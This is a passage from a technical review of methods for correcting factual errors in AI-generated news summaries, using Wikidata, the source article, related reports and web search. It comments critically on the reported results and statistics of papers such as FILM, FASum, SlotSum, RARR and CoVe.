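|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No | 68.72% | 73.40% | +4.68 |
| Location | Yes | 64.29% | 65.32% | +1.03 |
| Person | No | 79.95% | 76.07% | −3.88 |
| Person | Yes | 79.80% | 72.63% | −7.17 |
| Organisation | No | 66.80% | 50.08% | −16.72 |
| Organisation | Yes | 73.96% | 55.50% | −18.46 |

The gain for locations missing from the article is the paper's best evidence that outside facts help. Dong and colleagues also had a second T5 model, with no memory of facts, refill the same blanks. Its accuracy on these locations was 68.73%, about the same as the draft's, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

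This control is imperfect because FILM and T5 differ in design and pre-training as well as in memory. Repeating the test with FILM's memory switched off would have isolated the memory's effect.

The losses for people and organisations probably have two causes. Wikidata's one-hop facts supply fewer of the missing names for these types, as the coverage figures showed. The procedure also blanks out every name of the chosen type, so FILM has to recover even the correct ones.

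Dong and colleagues separately tested how often FILM can do that by blanking out names in the journalists' own summaries, where the rest of each sentence was reliable. On the development set, which is used for checks before the final test, FILM recovered 95% of the locations that appeared in the article and 70% of those that did not. For people, the figures were 75% and 65%, and for organisations they were 50% and 40%. T5's drafts already had about 67% to 74% of organisations right, so a model that recovers half of them or fewer will usually do more harm than good.

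One remedy would be to keep the draft's name unless the memory contains strong evidence against it. The paper does not test this rule or report how the second T5 model did on people and organisations, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the facts and how much from refilling names that were already right.

The automatic measure can also count FILM's correct names as errors. If the reference has "Manhattan" and FILM changes "Manhattan" to "New York City" in the summary, the new name may be true but counts as an error because its identifier doesn't match. This could explain some of the losses, though probably not a fall of 17 points for organisations.

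In the published version, accuracy for all locations rises from 66.31% to 70.60% after revision, while the preprint gives 71.60%. Neither revised figure fits the figures for each type well, because those would average about 69.0% if the mix of names had stayed the same as in the drafts. The figures for each type are therefore a better guide than the overall one.

On the CNN/Daily Mail subset, where most of the names are already in the article, FILM made almost no difference. Accuracy rose from 29.58% to 30.31% for locations missing from the article and fell from 72.45% to 72.25% for those in it. The T5 model without a memory did better on the names in the article, at 74.88%.

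### Why the FactCC score fell

On XSum, the FactCC score fell from 22.84 to 21.32 after FILM revised the summaries, which suggests that the revised summaries were less well supported by the article. Dong and colleagues attribute lower scores of this kind to the added outside knowledge.

But the FactCC score also fell to 21.32 for the T5 model without a memory. Wikidata facts can't have caused that drop, so there is no reason to attribute the same drop with FILM to them. Refilling the blanks may have disturbed the sentences in both cases.

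The share of names in the summary that also occur in the article is a simpler measure, and it fits the explanation better. It fell from 73.85% to 73.15% with FILM and rose to 74.21% with the other model, so FILM brought in slightly more names from outside the article. ROUGE-1 fell only slightly, from 45.14 to 45.09. FILM outputs the standard Wikidata name of each entity, which can lower ROUGE even when it has chosen the right entity.

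### The human test

Because the automatic scores disagree, the human ratings matter more. According to the preprint, Dong and colleagues drew 100 summaries that mentioned locations and dropped four because of errors in finding the names. Three people rated each of the remaining 96, giving 288 ratings. They saw the article, the reference, the summary with its blank, and the two competing names in random order. The researchers encouraged them to use a search engine if they could not decide from the article and the reference.

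| Rating | Share | Implied number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Revised name better | 26.7% | 77 |
| Original name better | 22.3% | 64 |
| Both factual | 17.7% | 51 |
| Both wrong | 31.3% | 90 |

The shares add up to only 98%, which leaves about six ratings unaccounted for.

The published paper describes the result as a 19.7% relative increase in preference and reports it as significant in a two-sample t-test (p < 0.05). The preprint includes no significance test. The published percentages do not seem to support the claim.

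A simple check is a sign test, which sets aside the ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 77 to 64. In 141 tosses, the average is 70.5 heads and the standard deviation is √141 / 2, or about 5.9. A count of 77 is about one standard deviation above the average, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.31. To reach 0.05, the split would have to be about 83 to 58. Comparing the two shares as if they came from separate samples of 288 ratings, which is closer to the test named in the paper, still gives a p of about 0.22.

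Even these calculations overstate the evidence for a difference, because they treat the ratings as independent. Three people judged each pair of names and agreed well (kappa 0.74). If they had agreed completely, the ratings would amount to about 26 summaries against 21, with a p-value of about 0.56. The appropriate p-value is probably between 0.31 and 0.56.

The human test therefore neither establishes nor rules out that FILM's locations are better. Among the ratings with a preference, 55% favoured the revision, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 63% before adjusting for repeated ratings of the same summary. A modest gain like the one in the automatic results would be hard to detect in a sample this small.

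The most practical finding may be that raters judged both the original and the revised name wrong in 31.3% of ratings. Even if the revised location was correct every time raters preferred it, it would be correct in only about 44% of ratings. The automatic measure gave about 70%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Raters judged only locations, so there is no human evidence on whether the losses for people and organisations are as large as they appear.

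### Filling the gaps in a template

FILM starts with a full draft and removes the names. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2024) proposes SlotSum, a system that leaves gaps from the start. SlotSum summarises web pages about a person as a short biography. It first writes a template with labelled slots such as "birth date" and "current club", then predicts the missing values from the web pages. If an external list of facts has an entry with a similar label, SlotSum uses that value instead.

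The test of SlotSum covered artists and footballers, not news. The facts came from WikiBio, not Wikidata. WikiBio is a collection of structured data about people with Wikipedia biographies. SlotSum is built on BART, which was also the main comparison.

| System | External facts | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | None | 45.96 | 0.416 |
| SlotSum | None | 46.14 | 0.207 |
| SlotSum | Used to fill slots, with other slots left empty | 59.91 | 0.585 |
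| BART | Labels only, added to the input | 48.05 | 0.304 |
| BART | Labels and values, added to the input | 69.88 | 0.842 |

Without external facts, the template lowered the FactCC score, because the model filled in slots such as birth date even when the web pages didn't contain the information. Giving BART only the labels had a similar effect. ROUGE-1 rose but FactCC fell, because the labels specified which details to include without supplying them. XSum's references create the same problem when they train a summariser to include an age in any story about a defendant.

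SlotSum improved greatly with the facts, but BART did better when it received the same facts in its input. When the facts were also added to SlotSum's input, its ROUGE-1 reached 68.08 and its FactCC score 0.787, still slightly below BART's. The benefit therefore came mainly from the facts rather than the template.

Simply adding facts worked much better here than in the XSum experiment. The biographies averaged only 13 facts each, all about their subjects, whereas each XSum article had hundreds of facts about any place it mentioned. The references were the openings of Wikipedia biographies, which usually give the same details as the structured data, while a news story's opening sentence is much less predictable.

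Zhu and colleagues also wrote three questions about each of 20 biographies, and three annotators tried to answer them from the generated summaries. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned none, and a question the summary did not answer earned 0.1. The average score per biography was 1.458 for BART, 1.460 for SlotSum without external facts and 2.075 for SlotSum with them. Although the sample is small, this result supports the view that the external facts raised the score. The test did not include BART with facts in its input.

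SlotSum can correct only the facts in its slots. In its summary of the footballer Marc Muniesa, it first predicted that he was born on 23 June 1989, and the external facts corrected this to 27 March 1992. But the template also called him Portuguese, when he is Spanish, and this could not be corrected because nationality was part of the fixed wording. FILM has a similar limit, since it changes names but not the words between them.

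His club raises the same problem with dates. The external data list Stoke City as his "current club" but date his time there from 2013 to 2018. The paper appeared in 2024, yet a summary that said he still played for Stoke would match the reference.

Zhu and colleagues left large language models out of the comparison because such models may have memorised the answers. When they asked ChatGPT about Muniesa without giving it any documents, it gave his nationality, birth date and birthplace correctly. A current model may gain less from an external list of facts about people like him than BART did in 2024.

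### Wikidata facts for large language models

Current models accept far longer inputs than T5 did, so developers could repeat the XSum experiment without discarding most of the facts. Searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model received Wikidata triples while summarising news, though one may exist elsewhere.

Some summarisers use a knowledge graph that contains no outside facts. Vuong Tuan, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization*, build a graph from the documents they summarise. This graph can help a model relate those documents to each other, but it can't supply a county that none of them mentions.

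The closest experiment gave Wikidata facts to models that judge news summaries. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with correct summaries of articles from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. They left some unchanged, added a true Wikidata description to others, and added a description of something else to the rest. For example, "Belfast" could be described as "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America". The models then had to sort the 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one.

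In the most successful procedure, the model compared each claim with the article, identified what information was missing, and searched for it. The model in this comparison appears to be Llama3-8B, a small open model.

| Outside evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None, with the simplest instructions | 0.328 |
| Wikidata | 0.313 |
| Notes about each entity written by GPT-4o | 0.464 |

Random guessing would score about 0.319, so the model did no better than chance with Wikidata. This is surprising because the true additions came from Wikidata. Qi and colleagues blame the matching of names to entries. They report the same problem with a Wikipedia-based method, which found relevant knowledge for only 55.2% of the entities. The result is evidence about poor retrieval more than about the value of the facts. It shows that a large and mostly accurate database helps little if the program can't find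 the right entry.

GPT-4o's notes worked better partly because a language model can write something about almost any name. But the notes could contain errors, and they would be least reliable for the obscure or recently changed facts that a database is supposed to provide.

### Indirect evidence from answering questions

Question-answering tests isolate the effect of a memory of facts better. Verga and colleagues compared their model with an otherwise similar one that had no such memory. With the memory, accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 53.4% to 63.3%. On the questions that the stored Wikidata facts could answer, it rose from 59.1% to 73.9%.

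The memory could also take in new facts without further training. In one test, accuracy was 38.7% when Verga and colleagues removed the relevant facts from both the training text and the memory, and it rose to 48.0% when they put the facts back into the memory alone. This would be useful for summarizing news about a person who became newsworthy after the model's training ended.

Replacing an old fact was much harder. Verga and colleagues replaced the answer to every test question with a plausible false one and updated the memory to match. The model gave the new answer only 30% of the time. A similar conflict between old and new facts arises in news summarisation when someone new takes office.

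These results apply only partly to summaries. A trivia question names its subject and has a definite answer, often one link away from that subject in the knowledge graph. The right name for a blank in a news summary may not be in any database, and sometimes the best summary would omit the detail. The model was also small by current standards, so its figures can't be used to predict how today's systems would perform.

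In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) use Wikidata to choose among a language model's own answers. The right answer is often among the model's candidates but not ranked first. Their program finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between the entities in the question and each candidate, and a second model ranks the candidates using features of those paths. They report consistent improvements on factual questions.

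The same method could work for the Wimblington draft. Cambridgeshire is one link from Wimblington and Oxfordshire is farther away, so the ranking would probably favour the right county, though a short path doesn't prove that a place belongs in the story.

Salnikov and colleagues also tried turning triples into fluent sentences before giving them to the ranking model, but the conversion sometimes introduced errors. One program turned the fact that Mount Rainier is on the continent of North America into "The summit of North America is called Mount Rainier", though the continent's highest mountain is Denali. It also wrote that the novelist Louisa May Alcott and the fictional girl Ramona Quimby were men, though the graph linked both to "female". The plain strings that Dong and colleagues added to their articles read awkwardly but can't distort facts in this way.

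## Taking facts from the article or the web instead

Wikidata lists Wimblington as a place in Cambridgeshire, but it doesn't list who scored last night or whose lawyer made a statement. Those facts are usually in the source article and in other reports of the same event. Several research groups have built systems that take facts from these texts, so they don't have to match names to a database or wait for volunteers to update it.

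### Facts from a single sentence

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) tried this on Gigaword headlines, where a system condenses the first sentence of an article. One such sentence said the return of Bosnian Muslims was delayed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to take them home. An ordinary encoder-decoder wrongly wrote that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia.

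Their system, FTSum, adds facts from the sentence as a second input:

1. An open information extraction program finds triples such as (repatriation, was postponed, Friday). Their parts are words from the text, so they need no database entries.
2. The program finds nothing in about 15% of sentences. A grammar parser adds partial facts, such as a verb and its subject.
3. FTSum turns the facts into short phrases and processes them with a second encoder.
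4. At each step, the decoder mixes the information from the two encoders:

context = g × sentence + (1 − g) × facts

The model sets g, the weight on the full sentence, between 0 and 1. By the end of training, g averaged 0.415, so the extracted facts had more weight than the sentence. The model gave the sentence most weight when the facts were poor. Among the 100 cases with the highest g, ten had no extracted facts and nearly 60% contained a placeholder for an unknown word.

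Cao and colleagues then inspected the headlines for 100 random sentences. Faithful headlines rose from 68 to 87, and headlines with false content fell from 27 to 6. The rest, 5 before and 7 after, were too incomplete to judge. The 21-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 31, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is a much larger improvement than any in the Wikidata experiments, but the task was easier because a single sentence contains few facts and the system doesn't have to find the relevant ones among hundreds. The extracted facts averaged 18 words and the sentences 31, so some of the gain may come from directing the model to the main clause. Cao and colleagues also don't mention hiding which system had written each headline.

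### A graph of the whole article

*Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* applies the idea to whole articles with a system called FASum. Three of its researchers had also worked with Gunel on the Wikidata embeddings, but here they argue for taking facts from the article itself. They think general-purpose knowledge graphs are more useful for commonsense knowledge, while news is full of people and relations that are new to the system. They also want summaries that don't conflict with the article.

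The researchers use ConceptNet as their example of a general-purpose graph. Their argument applies less well to Wikidata, which holds many facts about named people and places, such as Cambridgeshire, that aren't common sense. They did not test a version of FASum that used ConceptNet or Wikidata, so the experiment can't show which source works better.

FASum extracts an average of 165 triples from a CNN/Daily Mail article and 85 from an XSum article. Every subject, relation and object becomes a point in a graph, with links from the subject to the relation and from the relation to the object. A graph attention network then adjusts the vector of each point according to its neighbours. While writing, the decoder applies attention to these points as well as to the article's words. The weight on point j is

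weight(j) = exp(s · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s · eₖ)

where s represents the summary so far and eⱼ is the vector of point j. FASum builds a new graph for every article, so an unfamiliar name causes no special difficulty.

The links have no direction, however, so "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" would give the same three points and two links. The ordinary encoder still processes the words in order, but the graph adds little about who did what to whom.

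The table compares FASum with UniLM, a pre-trained model, and with a version of FASum that has no graph. For the human scores, three crowd workers rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 3.

| System | FactCC, CNN/Daily Mail | FactCC, XSum | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | Human score for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 85.0 | 80.6 | 41.03 | 2.59 |
| FASum | 87.8 | 81.5 | 40.53 | 2.74 |
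| UniLM | 87.2 | 83.2 | 43.33 | 2.65 |

The graph raised the FactCC score by 2.8 points on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.9 on XSum. The smaller gain on XSum is expected, because the graph contains nothing beyond the article and many XSum errors concern details the article lacks. ROUGE-1 fell slightly on both datasets.

Human raters also preferred FASum. Its lead over UniLM was statistically significant, although the raters agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.32). In one example about two Real Madrid players, the version without a graph attributed five goals to Gareth Bale, while FASum correctly attributed two to Bale and five to Cristiano Ronaldo.

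The researchers also measured how many of a summary's triples match the article:

matching rate = correct triples / (correct triples + wrong triples)

A triple counts as wrong if the article has a triple that differs from it only in the subject or only in the object. The graph raised this rate from 53.8% to 65.0%. However, the measure favours FASum, because FASum takes the same kind of triple as input.

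A later system, *KATSum*, adds a filter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) extract triples from the article, turn them into TransE vectors, and train a classifier to keep those likely to belong in the summary. They report that the system significantly reduces factual errors, but they measured only ROUGE, which they describe as unable to identify such errors. With a BERT encoder, ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 32.5 to 41.4. The starting score was seven points below that of See and colleagues' 2017 system, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a graph would add to a good summariser.

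### Putting the right name back

The FASum researchers also built a separate corrector that can revise any system's summary. They made its training data by replacing a name in a reference summary with another of the same type from the article. The corrector learned to restore the original summary from the article and the altered version. It trained on about 3 million such examples for CNN/Daily Mail and 551,000 for XSum.

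One summary by a system called Bottom-Up said that Valerie Braham had died in the January 2015 attacks in Paris. She was the widow of a victim, Philippe Braham, and the corrector replaced her name with his. In another summary, the corrector replaced Raúl Castro with Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela. It also corrected a UniLM summary that attributed a statement by one man's lawyer to the lawyer for the other side.

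Wikidata could have supplied Maduro's office and perhaps Philippe Braham's name, but almost certainly not which lawyer made the statement.

The corrector changed 48.3% of Bottom-Up's summaries on CNN/Daily Mail, usually by no more than three words or word pieces. Crowd workers then compared the original and corrected versions of 100 changed summaries from each system.

| Original summary by | Corrected version better | Original better | No difference |
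|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 42.3% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| UniLM | 31.2% | 20.4% | 48.4% |

Most changes either helped or made no difference, but the corrector did more harm and less good with UniLM, the stronger summariser. UniLM summaries were judged better after correction about three times for every two times they were judged worse.

The FactCC scores show a different pattern, rising from 83.9 to 85.3 for Bottom-Up but falling from 87.2 to 87.0 for UniLM, even though raters on balance preferred the corrected UniLM summaries. Like the corrector, FactCC was trained on swapped names, so it should be good at recognising the kind of error the corrector learned to repair.

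### Several reports of the same event

Other news reports can supply recent details that both the article and Wikidata lack. In *MIRANEWS*, Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2021) collected about 150,000 article-summary pairs, each with one to four related articles that editors of the news site Newser had linked to the same story. The task is still to summarise the main article, using the others as background.

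In one example, the main article calls the comedian Joan Rivers only "Rivers", while a related article gives her full name. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning rated 27.7% of the facts in the reference summaries as closer to something in a related article than to anything in the main one. The main article may still have contained some of these facts in different words.

Xu and colleagues also checked 30 items by hand. The human-written summaries contained 22 details that the main article did not support. Related articles supplied 11 of them, 10 were true as general knowledge, and one was wrong. A database might have helped with some of those 10, so databases and related articles could complement each other.

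The next table counts unsupported or misused details in BART's summaries of the same 30 items.

| Input to BART | False additions | True from general knowledge | Found only in related articles | Misused details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main article only | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| With the openings of related articles | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| With automatically selected sentences | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| With sentences selected using the reference | 3 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

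Xu and colleagues report that related articles reduced false additions by 55%. That figure comes from the last row, where false additions fell from seven to three when the program chose sentences by comparing them with the reference summary. A newsroom would have no reference summary. The second row is more useful because adding the openings of the related articles doesn't require one and left no false additions. With 30 summaries, though, a difference of a few errors could be due to chance.

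Extra articles can also cause new mistakes. One set of reports covered about 3,000 newly released emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state and described her frequent contact with the adviser Sidney Blumenthal. When its input included those reports, BART wrote that the emails had gone to her husband.

A graph can help a model distinguish conflicting reports. The 2026 system by Vuong Tuan and colleagues uses a language model to extract people, places, numbers and the relations between them from all the articles. Some links in the graph mark contradictions, so if one report gave 40 deaths and another 52, the graph could keep both figures and record that they conflict.

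The program then divides the graph into groups of closely connected entities, summarises the most important groups and merges the results, instructing the model to highlight conflicts as it merges. A second component summarises the articles directly, and a third extracts key sentences. The system then combines all three outputs.

Vuong Tuan and colleagues report leading or competitive performance on four datasets in English and Vietnamese. The design suits developing stories, where Wikidata would at best hold one of the competing figures. But it depends on the language model to extract the relations correctly, and a false link in the graph would introduce an error into the summary.

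### Searching the web for evidence

Newser's editors had already found the related reports, but a corrector that searches the web has to find its own evidence. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested this approach on 819 news summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark introduced in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023).

Its creators took articles from Google News in February 2023, along with the short descriptions in the web pages' metadata. They kept only descriptions that an annotator found accurate and well written. GPT-3.5 then made many small edits to each one, and annotators decided whether the edited version still agreed with the article. One original summary said that European Commission employees had to delete TikTok from their work phones, and an inaccurate edited version said that they did not have to.

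Many edits were harmless changes of wording. Annotators labelled 39.2% of the 819 summaries, or about 321, as consistent with the article, so a good corrector should leave those unchanged. The summaries are variants of a much smaller number of originals, so the sample is less diverse than 819 unrelated summaries would be.

Vladika and colleagues used two correction methods, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) and RARR. In both, a language model writes questions about the summary, answers them using evidence and revises the summary. RARR's instructions include six worked examples, while CoVe's include no example revision. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o-mini as the model and searched the web with Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

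The table gives the results for RARR. The first two scores come from G-Eval, which uses a language model as a judge. The last score is a classifier's average probability, in percent, that the corrected summary contradicts the original accurate one.

| Evidence | Factuality | Overall quality | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 62 | 65 | 40 |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 69 | 35 |
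| Google snippets | 56 | 67 | 32 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 60 | 40 |
| Passages from full web pages | 50 to 51 | 63 to 64 | 30 to 32 |
| The original article | 67 | 75 | 19 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but RARR's factuality scores were lower with every form of web evidence than with the model's own knowledge. CoVe's score rose from 45 to 50 with Google. Across both methods and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, search snippets led to a higher factuality score than the model's own knowledge in three of 12 comparisons, a lower score in eight and the same score in one.

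The other columns support their conclusion better, since snippets from Bing and Google improved overall quality and reduced contradictions. The factuality instructions may explain part of the disagreement, because they require the judge to heavily penalise any new fact that the comparison text does not support. A true detail from the web could therefore lower the score, just as a true fact from Wikidata can.

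Two features of the test may have biased its results for search in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, about 17 months after the events, so it may have learned about them in training. It would know much less about today's news, so search would have a greater advantage there. Search engines also often display a page's metadata description as the snippet, and SummEdits took its accurate summaries from those descriptions. Some searches may therefore have returned the right answer almost word for word, which would make snippets look better than they are for ordinary summaries.

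The original article was the best source on all three measures. It more than halved the contradiction score compared with the model's own knowledge, and raised CoVe's factuality score from 45 to 63. A summariser normally has the article already, so searching the web to correct errors that conflict with the article adds unnecessary work.

The study has no score for the summaries before correction, so it can't show whether any of these methods improved them on average. The human ratings also don't establish which evidence is best. Twenty-five computer science students rated corrected versions of only ten summaries, all based on Bing snippets. RARR averaged 0.68 out of 1 for quality, and CoVe averaged 0.54.

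### How a correction adds errors

A corrector can replace a right detail with a wrong one. In one SummEdits example, the original summary described a new James Webb Space Telescope image of Pandora's Cluster, a huge group of galaxies. The edited version called the image "old" and changed "astronomers" to "biologists". One correction, apparently by RARR, restored both words but also changed the subject to an image of the centre of our own galaxy. The telescope had taken that picture too, but the article was about the image of Pandora's Cluster.

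This is more likely when the search is done long after the event, because newer pages about the same person or object compete with the right ones. Wikidata's undated facts cause a similar problem.

Correctors can also replace the news with background. With Google snippets, CoVe turned the telescope story into a general description of the instrument's purpose. It correctly added that the telescope can capture images of Pandora's Cluster, but removed the news that it had captured one.

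In another case, the original said that police had arrested the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up, on fraud charges. CoVe's version reported the arrest and then said that there was no information about it. CoVe had probably found no answer to one of its questions and then written that none existed.

Full web pages seem to make this worse. When RARR used passages from full pages instead of snippets, its summaries contradicted the originals no more often, but the classifier more often found that they neither supported nor contradicted the originals. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference to irrelevant passages.

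Whether correction pays off depends on how good the draft is:

change in accuracy = share wrong × fix rate − share right × damage rate

Suppose a corrector fixes half of all wrong details and damages 5% of right ones. If 20% of the draft's details are wrong, accuracy rises by 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06, or six percentage points. If only 5% are wrong, accuracy falls by about two points. The same corrector can therefore help a weak summariser and harm a strong one, which fits the difference between Bottom-Up and UniLM.

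A corrector therefore has to identify which details to leave unchanged. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, GPT-4 distinguished accurate from inaccurate news summaries with a balanced accuracy of 83.3%, compared with about 90% for people. Pinpointing the error was harder. Even on a simpler set of summaries with known errors, only three of 16 models gave a fully correct explanation more than half the time. Current models are much stronger than these 2023 models, but a system that flags a summary for the wrong reason will still rewrite the wrong words.

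### A cautious corrector with three sources

In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) try to limit such damage by requiring stronger evidence before changing a summary. A language model, Qwen-Plus, splits the summary into claims. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five DuckDuckGo snippets.

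Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If their average exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus revises the claim with as few changes as possible. For example, ratings of 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.45, so the claim stays unchanged despite one model's high rating.

The test used 100 SummEdits summaries, of which 43 were accurate and 57 inaccurate.

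| Summaries | Factuality before | Factuality after |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 81 | 82 |
| 43 accurate | 99 | 99 |
| 57 inaccurate | 67 | 69 |

The system did no measurable harm to the accurate summaries, but it improved the inaccurate ones only slightly. A classifier scored the summaries for agreement with the original, giving the accurate ones an average of 84 and the inaccurate ones 21. Correction raised the average for the inaccurate summaries to 25, about the gain expected from completely repairing four of the 57. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no edits.

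Their headline comparison, which looks far more impressive, uses scores from two different test set-ups. They scored 82, compared with 60 for RARR with Bing and 67 for RARR with the original article, and describe this as a 22-point lead over the strongest rival that did not use the article. But they copied the rival scores from Vladika and colleagues, who used all 819 summaries and worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen-Plus judged the new summaries.

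The new system's score is not comparable with that of RARR with Bing. Qwen-Plus gave the uncorrected summaries 81, already 21 points more than RARR with Bing, so the new system's corrections account for only one point of its 22-point lead. The new system, unlike RARR with Bing, also had the article among its evidence.

The human ratings are hard to reconcile with so few changes. Three raters compared the original and corrected versions of 50 summaries, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. An average rise of 0.36 across 50 summaries is 18 points in total. One summary can gain at most four points, so at least five would have to improve. If the system repaired about four summaries in every 100, it would repair only about two in a sample of 50. The sample may have included more successful corrections than usual, but the paper doesn't say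 how many of the 50 summaries changed.

The experiment can't show whether Wikipedia or the web added anything useful. Inaccurate SummEdits summaries conflict with their articles by design, so the article alone should usually be enough to correct them. A fair test of outside evidence would need errors that the article can't resolve.

### Which source can correct which error

The next table applies this distinction to errors from earlier examples. It assumes that the program finds the right entry or report, but in the experiments it often did not.

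| Problem in the summary | Source article | Wikidata | Other news reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement attributed to the wrong lawyer | Yes | No | If they quote it |
| Ronaldo's five goals credited to Bale | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| "Vice President Joe Biden" for President Biden | Yes | Yes, with dates | Yes |
| Oxfordshire instead of Cambridgeshire for the Wimblington fire | No | Yes | Probably |
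| No mention of the investigation into that fire | No | No | Yes |
| Google's founding year copied from a mistaken article | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented age for a local defendant | Only by deletion | Unlikely | Sometimes |

The article is a more reliable source than a knowledge graph for correcting misquotations and confused names, and using it takes less work. Another news report is often the only source for a recent development, though it may describe a later stage of the story. For example, a summary with an updated death toll could be correct today but still misrepresent the article.

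Using outside evidence also requires deciding what the summary is for. If a newspaper wants a summary of its own report, correcting a wrong founding year in the summary would hide the report's error. An editor might prefer a warning, so that someone can correct the article too.

Fixing the invented age requires no outside evidence. The article doesn't give the right number, but checking the summary against it would show that nothing supports "25", and the system could then remove the number. The FASum corrector learned to replace a wrong name with a different one, and FILM, the Wikidata-based corrector, has to fill every blank, so neither learned when to leave a detail out.
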